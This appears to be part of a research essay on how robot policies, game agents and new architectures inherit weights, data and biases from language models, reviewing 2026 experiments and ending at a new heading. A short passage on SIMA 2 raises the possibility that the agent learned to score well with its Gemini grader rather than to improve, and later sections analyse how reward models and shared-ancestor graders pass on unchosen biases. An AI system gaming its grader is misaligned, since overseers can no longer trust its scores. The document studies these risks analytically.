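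Some of what SIMA 2 can do comes from Gemini. Its gameplay training was in English, yet it follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin. When a user sends an axe emoji and a tree emoji, it chops down a tree. SIMA 2 succeeds about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, which learned language only from the descriptions attached to gameplay. In Minecraft, which neither agent had trained on, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories and SIMA 1 in two. The agents also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate Gemini's contribution.

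However, Gemini performed poorly without the gameplay training. Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in the training games and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. The training also lowered SIMA 2's scores relative to the original model, by about 8% in coding, 15% in mathematics and 20% in science.

On a fixed set of tasks in the survival game ASKA, the agent at first passed fewer than a quarter, but after several rounds of self-improvement it passed all of them and beat the average score of experienced human players. Gemini awarded those scores, which also served as the training reward, so part of the rise may only mean that the agent had learned what Gemini scores highly. A longer test provides somewhat more independent evidence. After practising on tasks that Gemini had chosen, the agent followed a person's instructions much further through the game than before, and built a shelter within an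 hour.

### Robots with a language model inside

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model joined to an image encoder so that it can take images as well as text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy made by training a VLM further to output movements. *π0.5* (2025) describes a VLA from Physical Intelligence that can clean up homes it has never been in. The policy combines PaliGemma, a VLM from Google, with a new network of 300 million weights called an action expert. PaliGemma has about 3 billion weights, according to *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of how VLAs work internally, so around nine-tenths of the policy's weights came from a VLM.

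Given pictures from the robot's cameras and an instruction such as "clean the kitchen", the VLM first writes a smaller task, such as "open the fridge door". The action expert then refines random numbers, over several passes, into a sequence of 50 small movements. The robot carries out some or all of them, and the cycle repeats. The action expert receives the VLM's internal activity as input, but the VLM does not receive the action expert's. The inherited VLM therefore interprets the scene and chooses what to do, and the new action expert works out how to move.

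Developers try to protect what a system inherits. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, explain that attaching an untrained action expert to a vision-language model (VLM) can damage what the VLM knows. A technique called knowledge insulation prevents the action expert's errors from changing the VLM's weights, while the VLM learns separately from a simplified version of the actions. The technique is meant to preserve knowledge, but it would presumably help preserve unwanted dispositions too.

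Physical Intelligence has since added RL and a world model. A later version practised folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, and learned from its own attempts and from experts' corrections. On the hardest of these tasks, RL more than doubled how much work it completed. The next version, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), added the world model and was built on a newer Google VLM, Gemma 3. An instruction such as "open the fridge door" does not specify how to grip the handle, so the world model generates pictures of how the scene should look once the step is done, and the policy uses them as goals.

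This world model also descends from a language model, so adding it brought in a second set of inherited weights. Ai and colleagues started it from BAGEL, a model with 14 billion weights that generates and edits images. BAGEL's builders had started from Qwen2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

NVIDIA has kept a vision-language model (VLM) in its GR00T robot models while repeatedly changing it. Kadam and Parsa list four versions, from N1 to N1.7, each with a different or updated VLM. NVIDIA froze the VLM completely in one version and retrained its top four layers in the next.

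It is harder to say what a VLA would lose without its VLM. In one test, π0.5's developers removed the web data they normally mix into robot training. According to Kadam and Parsa, this mainly hurt performance with unfamiliar objects, and the effect on overall success was not statistically significant. But the policy still started from PaliGemma, which had already been trained on web data.

### Swapping the language model for a video model

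Most vision-language models (VLMs) learn mainly from still images with text, which contain little information about how things move. A world-action model (WAM) is a robot policy built on a model that has learned to predict video. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) defines it as a policy that couples choosing actions with predicting what the robot will observe. In the simplest design, the video model generates a video of the task being done, and a second network works out which movements would produce what the video shows. A mistake in the video can therefore lead to a wrong movement. Some other designs save time by using the video model's internal features without finishing the video, while others generate video and movements together.

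People still want to tell a WAM what to do, so it needs some way to process language, even though it looks like a complete replacement for the language model. In Zhang and colleagues' general formula, the policy receives an instruction in words along with the camera image.

Two of the best-known WAMs do this with a pretrained text encoder, a network that converts text into numbers. Cosmos Policy is built on an NVIDIA video model that encodes text with T5, a Google language model. DreamZero is built on Alibaba's video model Wan 2.1, which uses a multilingual relative of T5. T5 was trained to fill in missing stretches of text, but these systems keep only the encoder half, so they inherit nothing that can write a plan or hold a conversation. The encoder might misinterpret an instruction, but that is a much smaller worry than a faulty planner. Both video models were also trained on clips with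 captions written by VLMs, so some language-model output reached the WAMs as data.

Other builders keep the VLM and add the video model. In *World Pilot*, Lin, Cui and colleagues (2026) added a frozen copy of Cosmos Policy to a VLA based on Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's VLM. The WAM sends the VLA one set of signals about how the scene is likely to change and another indicating a rough movement. They tested the combined system on two sets of simulated tasks. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 altered versions of simple tasks, with changes such as different lighting or camera positions, and RoboCasa has longer kitchen tasks.

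| Policy | LIBERO-Plus | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 80.5% | 54.0% |
| Cosmos Policy alone | 79.7% | 67.1% |
| Both together | 84.7% | 65.5% |

Adding the WAM improved the VLA on both sets. Adding the VLA to the WAM helped only on the first, so these results don't clearly show that a robot needs a full VLM. The benchmarks may also undervalue language. Lin and colleagues note that a high score on the altered instructions in LIBERO-Plus reflects insensitivity to wording rather than real robustness.

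*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of adding a world model to the same policy, which was again based on Qwen3-VL. All four raised success on LIBERO-Plus, from 71.8% to between 72.9% and 76.2%. The best design added a separate prediction network, trained from scratch, which the action network uses at every layer.

Ma and colleagues also varied what the world model had to predict. For the design with the separate network, the largest gain on the altered tasks came from predicting the representations of V-JEPA 2.1, a video model built on LeCun's architecture. LeCun's alternative to language models can evidently also work as a component alongside one. With another of the four designs, however, predicting the same representations made the policy perform worse than it did with no world model.

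### Two systems without a language model

LeCun's architecture is called the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). His former group at Meta released V-JEPA 2 in 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting abstract representations of hidden parts of each clip. The team then froze the video encoder and used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a new predictor, which estimates how an action would change the scene.

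The resulting robot planner starts from a picture of the present scene and a picture of the goal. It tries many sequences of actions in its world model and picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The robot performs the first action, and the system plans again. The planner has no text encoder and no weights from a language model, so it is a real example of what the replacement view describes.

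To plan with V-JEPA 2, someone has to supply a picture of the goal. This works for moving a cup, but the result of "find out why the machine is making that noise" is hard to photograph. The V-JEPA 2 team left goals expressed in language to future work. To answer questions about videos, it connected the encoder to a language model.

Dreamer 4, from Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, contains no pretrained language model. It learned a world model of Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then trained with reinforcement learning entirely inside that model. In the real game it obtained diamonds, though rarely, a task that takes more than 20,000 keyboard and mouse actions.

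Before RL, however, Dreamer 4 learned to imitate the human players in its recordings, so its exploration began with sensible attempts. This is consistent with the exploration argument. Recordings of play were enough for one game, while SIMA 2, which has a language model, plays many games and can discuss what it is doing.

### New architectures with old weights

A builder can also replace the architecture of a language model and still keep what the model has learned. For example, VL-JEPA's predictor began as part of Llama, and its frozen video encoder comes from V-JEPA 2. LeCun's collaborators used random weights for a video-only system but language-model weights for one that handles text.

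LLM-JEPA (2025), which LeCun also worked on, is closer still to an ordinary language model. It keeps the usual next-word prediction training and adds a second task, such as predicting the representation of a piece of code from the representation of its description. The team tried it on new models, but many experiments started from existing ones, including Llama and Gemma.

An ordinary language model writes one token after another, while a diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills in many of them at once, over several passes. Dream 7B (2025) started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and trained on 580 billion further tokens. Qwen2.5 had trained on up to 18 trillion, so the conversion needed about 3% as much data. Fast-dLLM v2, released later that year, made a smaller change by producing text in blocks, and needed only about a billion tokens.

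LLaDA, an early diffusion language model, had shown that training from random weights also works. Its 8-billion-weight version was trained this way on 2.3 trillion tokens. But in late 2025, some of its developers built the 100-billion-weight LLaDA 2.0 by converting an existing model.

Other conversions replace attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones. The computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length, so some designs use a running summary instead. A 2025 method called RADLADS copies most of an existing model's weights and trains the new parts to reproduce what the old ones did. This takes 350 to 700 million tokens, less than 0.005% of the original training data. Converting a model with 72 billion weights cost under $2,000.

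Savings this large give builders a strong reason to reuse old weights whenever a new design can accept them. These designs can, because they still take in and produce text and keep most of the same layers. A design as different as the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects might be unable to use a language model's weights, in which case it could inherit only through the other routes.

Researchers are already using the new kinds of language model in robotics. In *MM-ACT*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a robot policy on MMaDA, a diffusion model for text and images, by adding 2,048 tokens that represent movements. On eight simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, the policy succeeded 43% of the time when trained only on movements and 52% when it also learned to write plans and predict images.

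### The systems side by side

The table runs roughly from the systems that inherit most to those that inherit least.

| System | What the builders added | What comes from a language model | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 | Gameplay training, RL | Starting weights, reasoning examples, tasks, scores | Weights, data, reward, frozen model |
| Reasoning models | RL | All starting weights | Weights |
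| Dream 7B | Parallel writing | All starting weights | Weights |
| π0.7 | Action expert, world model | Most of the policy, origin of the world model | Weights |
| AlphaEvolve | Evolutionary search, evaluator | Every proposed change | Frozen model |
| AlphaProof | Search, RL, proof checker | Small pretrained network, problems, guesses | Weights, data, frozen model |
| VL-JEPA | Prediction of representations | Predictor, text encoder | Weights |
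| Cosmos Policy, DreamZero | Video model, actions | Text encoder, captions | Frozen model, data |
| V-JEPA 2 planner, Dreamer 4 | World model, planning or RL | No working part | None of these |

The fifth route, research done by language models, is missing because papers seldom record it. For example, an engineer may well have used a chatbot to write some of Dreamer 4's code.

These systems are also a skewed sample. They come from published work, and a company with a promising design of its own would have good reason to keep it secret. Much of the published work is in robotics, where robot data is scarce and free vision-language models are easy to obtain. None of these systems is the general successor that the two views disagree about. The ones without a language model do jobs that involve no words, whereas a general successor would have to use language. It could inherit that ability from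 a language model or learn it afresh from human text, and none of these systems tests the second option on the scale of a general successor.

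## Experiments on how much a pretrained language model contributes

One way to measure how much a pretrained language model contributes to a system is to train the system twice, once from the pretrained weights and once from random ones. This is better evidence than the fact that many builders reuse language models, which convenience or habit could explain. Few teams can afford the comparison with a large chatbot, but robot policies are small enough. At least three teams ran it in 2026 with vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies built from vision-language models (VLMs).

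### Random weights against pretrained ones

*VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) presented a standard way to turn any VLM into a robot policy while adding less than 1% new weights. The policy receives one camera image and an instruction, and a small network called an action head converts the VLM's output into movements. All the weights then train on recorded demonstrations, with the same settings for every VLM.

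They tested the policies in simulation. In Calvin, a robot arm attempts five tabletop tasks in a row, and the score is the average number it completes. The scene's colours differ from those in training. In the SimplerEnv tasks, a policy trained on recordings of a real WidowX arm controls a simulated one. For three of the VLMs, they also trained the same network from random weights.

*StarVLA-α* (Ye, Gao et al., 2026) trained a single policy on data from several benchmarks and robots at once and changed only the starting weights. Its tests included LIBERO (tabletop tasks for one arm), RoboTwin (tasks for two arms) and RoboCasa (24 household tasks for a humanoid robot). *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang et al., 2026) trained a separate policy for each benchmark, averaged three rounds of testing and repeated everything with a second, more elaborate action head.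 The table gives its results with the simpler head.

| Study and VLM | Test | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Calvin (tasks out of 5) | 1.77 | 4.06 |
| Same | SimplerEnv, WidowX | 18.2% | 46.8% |
| Ye and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B | SimplerEnv, WidowX | 24.8% | 70.2% |
| Same | LIBERO | 77.5% | 97.8% |
| Same | RoboTwin, clean scenes | 65.6% | 88.7% |
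| Same | RoboCasa | 28.8% | 57.3% |
| Lin and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B | SimplerEnv, WidowX | 19.4% | 45.8% |
| Same | LIBERO, long tasks | 66.6% | 92.4% |
| Same | RoboCasa | 20.3% | 49.5% |

Models that started from pretrained weights did better than those that started from random weights in every comparison, by 20 to 45 percentage points on the tests that measure success rates. The more elaborate action head helped the randomly initialized model most, raising its score on RoboCasa from 20.3% to 30.1%, but a gap of more than 20 points remained on all three benchmarks.

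These gaps probably overstate how much pretraining helps, because the random-start policies were trained with settings chosen for pretrained ones. Zhang and colleagues tested four learning rates on pretrained models and then used the same settings for the random starts, but a network with random weights usually needs larger steps and longer training. Settings can change results a great deal. When Ye and colleagues raised the batch size, the number of examples a model sees before each update, from 64 to 1,024, success on the WidowX tasks rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. Someone training from scratch on a few tens of thousands of demonstrations would also not choose a network with seven billion weights. Zhang and colleagues describe their random-start results as a lower bound.

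All these policies learned by imitating demonstrations, not by trial and error, so the experiments do not test the argument that a system starting from scratch may never find its first reward. They point to a separate reason to reuse a pretrained model, which is that it generalises better from a limited number of examples, even when those examples show the robot exactly what to do.

### Whether a stronger model makes a better robot

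If better VLMs make better robots, builders have a reason to keep switching to the newest models, and their robots will inherit from the same models that run the leading chatbots. If not, an older or more specialised model might do just as well.

Ye and colleagues find that stronger models generally help. On RoboCasa, the success rate was 39.2% with Florence-2, an older and much smaller Microsoft model, 53.6% with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, and 57.3% with its successor, Qwen3-VL. The newer Qwen3.5 scored slightly lower there, at 56.1%, but scored highest on LIBERO and SimplerEnv.

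Zhang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that a VLM's general ability poorly predicts how well it will control a robot. They correlated nine VLMs' scores on standard tests of image understanding and reasoning with their success as robot policies. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. The correlation was 0.84 on Calvin, but −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on LIBERO. The best model on SimplerEnv was Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine.

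With only nine models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance. The correlation on Calvin meets this threshold, but the two negative correlations do not, so they are better evidence of no clear relation than of a harmful one. The ability scores are also rough, because Kosmos-2 and the two PaliGemma models had not been evaluated on most of the standard tests. The team instead used their results on a few specialised tests and lowered their scores to compensate.

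The two studies also differed in that Ye and colleagues mostly compared successive generations of one family of models, while Zhang and colleagues compared families trained for different purposes. Kosmos-2, for example, specialises in finding the object that a phrase refers to, which is useful to a robot but does little for its score on a general test. Within the Qwen family, Zhang and colleagues' SimplerEnv results look more like Ye's, with 48.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 56.3% for Qwen3-VL-4B.

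But this does not explain all of the disagreement, because the studies differ even about the same models. Ye and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL with 4 billion weights clearly beat the version with 2 billion on RoboCasa, by 57.3% to 50.7%. Lin and colleagues found almost no difference on that benchmark, 49.5% against 48.8%, and in the VLM4VLA tests the smaller version was the best of all nine models on both Calvin and LIBERO. Ye's policy may have needed the extra capacity because it had to learn several robots at once. Even there, doubling the size again to 8 billion added less than a point on RoboCasa.

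The differences among recent vision-language models (VLMs) depend on the test and are small compared with the gap between random and pretrained weights. A moderately good VLM therefore seems to provide most of the benefit.

### Which part of the model does the work

A VLM's advantage could come from its image encoder or its language model. Zhang and colleagues tested this by freezing one part at a time while training the rest to control the robot. Freezing the image encoder sharply lowered the Calvin score, from 4.06 to 2.82 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 3.51 to 0.50 with PaliGemma. Freezing the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input, lowered the score by at most 0.18.

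They conclude that the image encoder is the bottleneck and the language part matters less. The first half of this conclusion has good support. They also trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict robot movements from real photographs before they built the policy, and then froze its image encoder. Success on SimplerEnv was 27.6% without this extra training, 28.0% when it changed only the language model, and 45.7% when it also changed the image encoder. Because the photographs were real, unfamiliar simulated graphics cannot fully explain why the encoder needs to change. Learning to answer questions about pictures apparently does not teach a model to extract all the visual information needed to control a robot arm.

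The second half is weaker because the word embeddings are only the language model's input layer, and the many layers after them stayed trainable throughout. Freezing also shows only which part has to change. To find out which part contributed something useful from pretraining, someone would have to reset the language layers to random weights and keep the pretrained image encoder, or the reverse. The random-start comparisons reset the entire VLM at once, so they cannot separate the two contributions.

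Another approach is to test whether the policy uses language at all. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy based on Qwen3-VL-4B without the instructions. On RoboCasa it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same policy with instructions. It could usually infer the task from the image because, for example, a can beside an open drawer nearly always meant the same task.

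Lian and colleagues explain this with a bound from information theory. If *v* is what the robot sees, *ℓ* the instruction and *a* the action, then

*I*(*ℓ*; *a* | *v*) ≤ *H*(*ℓ* | *v*)

The left side is the information that the instruction and the action share once the scene is known. The right side is the uncertainty that remains about the instruction once the scene is known. If every scene goes with a single task, the right side is zero, and training on that data cannot teach the policy to use the instruction.

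Unlike the other parts of LIBERO, Goal uses the same scene for ten tasks. If the tasks are equally likely, seeing the scene leaves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of uncertainty about which one is intended, and a policy that picks at random should be right about one time in ten. The policy without instructions scored 9.8% on Goal, and the normal one scored 97.4%. On SimplerEnv, where the images looked unlike those in training, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while the normal one scored 55.2%.

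This helps interpret the random-start results on RoboCasa. Lin and colleagues' policy scored 29 points lower there when they discarded the pretrained weights of Qwen3-VL-4B, while Lian and colleagues' policy, built on the same model, scored only three points lower when they hid the instructions. The two teams used different action heads and training data, so the comparison is rough. But understanding the instructions can hardly account for most of the 29 points. The rest must come from something else in the weights, such as better visual features or layers that are generally easier to train. The language layers may still contribute, since they process the image as well as the words.

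Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied the internal activity of two current policies, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. They altered the instructions for 10,000 moments from LIBERO recordings by using synonyms or more general words, reversing a direction such as "left", naming an absent object, or leaving the instruction blank. They copied the internal activity from a run with the correct instruction into a run with the altered one, one layer at a time, and measured how much the predicted movement improved. A large improvement means that the layer carries information from the instruction that affects the movement.

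Both policies reacted strongly to blank instructions and especially to reversed directions. They reacted much less to general wording, which is reassuring, and to objects that did not exist. The second result is less reassuring, because a person told to pick up something that isn't on the table would stop. But the recordings came from LIBERO's long tasks, where Lian's policy succeeded 86% of the time without any instructions, so learning these tasks hardly required checking which object the instruction named. Wulff and Cangelosi also stress that their method shows whether words influence the movement, not whether the policy interprets them correctly.

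A robot can thus contain a full language model and make only modest use of it. This may not matter much for performance, but it matters more for safety because the unused abilities and dispositions are still in the weights, and a new kind of task could activate them.

### How robot training wears the model away

Some of what a VLM brings is lost when it is trained to control a robot. In *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded the instructions given to OpenVLA, a policy built on Meta's Llama 2, for example to "grasp the can". Its success at picking up a can fell from 36.7% to 12.1%. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, fell from 84.3% to 42.2%, even though the team had trained it on other reworded instructions. A chatbot would have no trouble with such a change. The image encoders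 had also deteriorated, and a simple classifier that used their output became worse at telling everyday objects apart.

Grover and colleagues fixed much of this with three changes. They gave the policy a second image encoder with frozen weights, wrote movements as strings of digits, and filled half of each training batch with ordinary pictures and text. OpenVLA's average success rate in familiar scenes rose from 35.0% to 78.5%. After these changes, rewording the instruction to pick up the can lowered its success rate by only about six points. This is consistent with the harm that Zhang and colleagues saw from freezing the only encoder, since a robot needs new visual features but does better if it can still use the old ones.

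Lin and colleagues found a similar effect in a training stage between the VLM and the robot policy. They taught Qwen3-VL-4B to locate objects, either by updating all its weights or by LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and largely preserves the original ones. The resulting policy scored 50.4% on RoboCasa after LoRA and 45.0% after full training, compared with 49.5% without this stage.

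The largest loss came from adding robot data. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL on 232,600 recordings of many different robots before training it on RoboCasa, its final success rate fell from 53.8% to 27.8%, about as low as their randomly initialized model had scored in joint training. The wrong kind of additional data can therefore cancel the benefit of pretraining.

Builders who want good performance therefore have a reason to protect the pretrained weights, even though this also preserves unwanted dispositions. If they don't, they will lose useful knowledge and perhaps the model's safety training too.

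### Starting from video

The random-start experiments show only that starting from a VLM is better than starting without pretraining. A more interesting comparison is with another pretrained model that has learned something other than language. World-action models (WAMs), which start from video prediction, are the obvious candidates.

A fair test would train a WAM and a VLA of similar size on the same robot data, with the same action network. Published comparisons fall short of this. *DiffWAM* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy built on Alibaba's video model Wan2.2-5B, which is trained to predict both what the scene will look like and how each frame will differ from the one before. The policy succeeded on 98.8% of LIBERO tasks, 92.65% of RoboTwin tasks and 88.3% of tasks with a real robot. But it was compared mainly with FastWAM, another WAM, so the results show that the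 extra prediction helps, not that a video model is a better starting point than a VLM.

Those figures look slightly better than those of the VLA from Ye and colleagues, which scored 97.8% on LIBERO and about 88% on RoboTwin. But the teams trained their policies differently, and Ye's policy had to handle several benchmarks at once, so such a small difference means little. In the World Pilot tests, the WAM roughly matched the VLA on LIBERO-Plus and beat it on RoboCasa, but the two differed in more than their starting weights. The hidden-instruction test also suggests that RoboCasa is a poor test of a language model's value.

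A video model seems able to replace a VLM as the main starting point for short manual tasks without an obvious loss. It has not replaced language models entirely, since DiffWAM, Cosmos Policy and DreamZero all keep a pretrained text encoder.

### LeCun's small text model

A text model could also learn by some method other than predicting words. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (29 October 2026) reported that a small text model built on LeCun's JEPA architecture matched an image model more closely than language models hundreds of times its size did. Cadot (2026), writing in the French technology magazine Numerama, presented this as a claim that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger (*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne*).

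The hypothesis in the paper's title, which dates from 2024, holds that models trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, come to represent the world in the same way. Balestriero and LeCun prove a version of it. If one JEPA learns from pairs of images and another from pairs of texts, and each pair describes a single scene, the two end up with the same representation except for a rotation. The proof assumes ideal conditions, including a finite world and perfectly completed training. It also assumes that the best solution is unique apart from rotation. According to PyTorchKR's *플라토닉 표현 정리* (2026), a Korean summary of the paper, this remains unproved for the training objective they used in practice.

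The agreement test used 1,024 pictures with matching texts. For each item, the image model (Meta's DINOv2) picks the ten most similar pictures, and the text model picks the ten most similar texts. The score is the average share of the ten that appear on both lists. Two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. The JEPA, with 109 million weights, scored 0.184, while the much larger Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B scored 0.154 and 0.151.

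This is a strong result for such a small model, but a narrow one. A text model scores well if it judges two descriptions similar when their pictures look similar. To predict the next word, a language model must also track grammar, tone and the course of an argument, among other things, and these affect which texts it treats as similar. The test does not measure reasoning, following instructions or choosing actions. The JEPA is only an encoder, so it cannot write a reply.

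The training data also gave LeCun's alternative to language models an advantage. It learned from texts that accompanied 940 million web images, so nearly all of its training text described pictures. Most of those texts came from LLaVA, a captioning system that combines a language model with the image encoder CLIP. It therefore learned largely from text that a language model had written, and the captions may have included some of the information CLIP encodes about visual similarity. PyTorchKR adds that the team set one training setting after seeing results on this benchmark.

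A smaller comparison in the paper is more informative because it isolates the training method. With the same texts and the same network, JEPA training needed 21.6 million samples to reach the agreement that next-word prediction reached with 900 million, about 42 times as many. This suggests that predicting words is an inefficient way to learn how descriptions relate to appearances. That could be important for robotics, because visual features seem to be much of what a policy needs from its starting model. Comparing a robot policy built on this encoder with one built on a VLM would test this directly.

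The methods can also work together. *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) added a JEPA objective to the training of language models, which then did better than models with standard training on tasks that included school mathematics and database queries. An improved version of LeCun's method might therefore become part of language models before it replaces them.

### Whether the advantage would last

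Starting from a pretrained model helps at current data sizes. RoboCasa supplies about 24,000 demonstrations and RoboTwin about 27,500, which is tiny compared with the text and images that a VLM has learned from. Robots in daily use could eventually record far more.

Pretraining might be worth a fixed amount of robot data, in which case its advantage would shrink to almost nothing as recordings accumulate. Or it might make every new demonstration more useful, so that a policy starting from scratch would always need several times as many. To tell which is true, researchers would have to train policies from both random and pretrained starts on several amounts of data and see whether the gap closes. The three studies compare them at only one amount per benchmark.

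Ye and colleagues varied the amount of data in a related experiment. They put Qwen3-VL through an extra stage of training on 630,000 robot recordings, some from robots like those in RoboTwin. With 50 demonstrations per RoboTwin task, this raised success from 50.3% to 63.6%, but with 550 per task, it added only 0.4 points. On RoboCasa, which uses a different robot, the same stage hurt performance, by 7 points with 10 demonstrations per task and by 18 points with 1,000. These results hint that a policy trained on plenty of data can gain little from a good starting point and still be held back by a bad one.

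When experience is unlimited, training from scratch can work better than starting from a pretrained language model, as it did in Han and colleagues' Go experiment. A robot's experience is limited because it cannot play itself millions of times a day and it breaks things when it fails. If simulators or large fleets removed that limit, the case for starting a robot's motor skills from a language model would become much weaker. A robot would still have to understand what people ask of it, and on LIBERO Goal, where the scene does not show which task is wanted, no policy could learn that from the scene alone.

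## Experiments on which faults carry over

A builder who reuses a language model for its skills also inherits its habits. RL may remove a bad habit, leave it unchanged or strengthen it, depending mostly on the reward.

### What RL does to a bad habit

Developers who use RL to turn a language model into an assistant usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the starting model gives response *y* in situation *x*, and *q*(*y* | *x*) the probability after training. If *r* is the reward, training looks for the *q* that maximises

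average *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* · KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* has moved from *p*, and *β* sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

*q*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) / *Z*(*x*)

*Z* only rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The new probability of each response is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(*r*/*β*).

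Suppose a model takes a harmful action 2% of the time, and all its other actions get the same reward. If the harmful action gets that reward too, its probability stays at 2%. If it gets 1 less and *β* is 0.5, its probability shrinks by a factor of e², which comes to about 0.3% after rescaling. If a faulty reward gives it 1 more, its probability rises to about 13%.

A fault that doesn't affect the reward therefore remains after training, and differences between the starting models also remain. If one model starts with ten times another's odds of taking the harmful action and both train on the same reward, the first model still has ten times the other's odds when training ends.

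Real training stops short of the exact solution, and changing a network's behaviour in one situation also changes it in others, as emergent misalignment shows in an extreme form. The formula is best read as a default, and real systems can depart from it in either direction.

Without the penalty, RL gives no such guarantee either way. Any policy that always picks a top-scoring action is then optimal. If the harmful action scores below the best one, complete training would eliminate it. If it ties for best, every mixture of the tied actions is equally good, and the harmful action's final share could be 0%, 2% or 100%, depending on which actions the system happened to sample and reinforce early on. RL from scratch usually omits this penalty because there is little point in staying close to a random network.

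### Reward models inherit preferences

For open-ended work, the reward usually comes from a reward model, typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a score. It learns from pairs of responses labeled to show which one people preferred. Training fits the scores *r* so that people prefer response A to response B with probability 1/(1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))). People should prefer a response that scores one point higher about 73% of the time.

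Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining*, tested whether these scores also reflect the language model a reward model is built on. They took ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 family and four on Google's Gemma 2, and compared the scores each gave to different one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing instead of the best.

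Psychologists have compiled lists of words about agency, meaning individual achievement (such as "freedom" and "success"), and communion, meaning relationships (such as "love" and "family"). The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. Among their ten top-scoring answers, the Llama-based models still had more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, while the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

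Several developers built these ten models, so differences in training methods might have caused the split. But an earlier study by some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues then traced the bias back through the stages of training by looking at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B themselves assign to the same words. The split was already present in the instruction-tuned versions and in the versions that had only been pretrained.

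The team also solved the RL formula for the reward, which gives *r* = *β* · log(*q*/*p*), plus a constant that does not affect the ranking. With Gemma as *p* and Llama as *q*, this is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The team weighted the result by how likely the two models were to use each word, so that words neither would use did not count. "Freedom" ranked highest and "Love" lowest, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion weights, and the gap mostly grew with size.

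To find out how long the bias lasts, the team trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap between the two narrowed only during roughly the first third of training. On a second dataset, roughly 100,000 preferences brought them close together. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and 100,000 preferences did not close their gap with either of the others.

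Two reward models from another group still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preferences. But that group's training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and may have preserved the bias too. Christian and colleagues trained their own models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged. Training all the weights might have removed more of the bias.

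A preference for freedom over love is not a serious fault, and one-word answers are weak evidence of how a model would judge a business plan. The experiments also measured only the scores, not the behaviour of systems trained on them. But no developer chose this preference, and the reward models had all done well on RewardBench, the standard test the team used to select them. A more harmful preference could go undetected in the same way.

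### When a system and its grader share an ancestor

Developers often build the policy (the system that RL trains) and its reward model from the same language model. A bias in that language model then enters the RL formula twice, through the starting probabilities *p* and through the reward *r*.

The two effects can reinforce or cancel each other. Suppose the ancestor gives two equally good answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. With an unbiased grader, the policy keeps that 60–40 split. Now suppose the grader adds a bonus of *β* · log *p* to each score, so that answers the ancestor was more likely to write score higher. The factor exp(*r*/*β*) becomes *p*, the new probability is proportional to *p*², and the split widens to about 69–31. If the grader subtracted the same amount instead, the split would be 50–50.

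Shared errors are also hard to notice. If the ancestor was trained on a false claim, the policy may repeat the claim and the grader may mark it correct, so high scores would show only that the two models agree.

A grader from another model family would only partly help, because all the large families train on much of the same internet text. A grader that is not a language model is safer where one exists. For example, AlphaProof's proof checker has no training data or weights in common with the network that writes the proofs. SIMA 2, Google's game-playing agent, started from a Gemini model's weights and was also trained on scores from Gemini.

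Starting from random weights would solve only part of this problem, because the factor exp(*r*/*β*) passes on a grader's bias whenever the starting model gives the behaviour a nonzero probability.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

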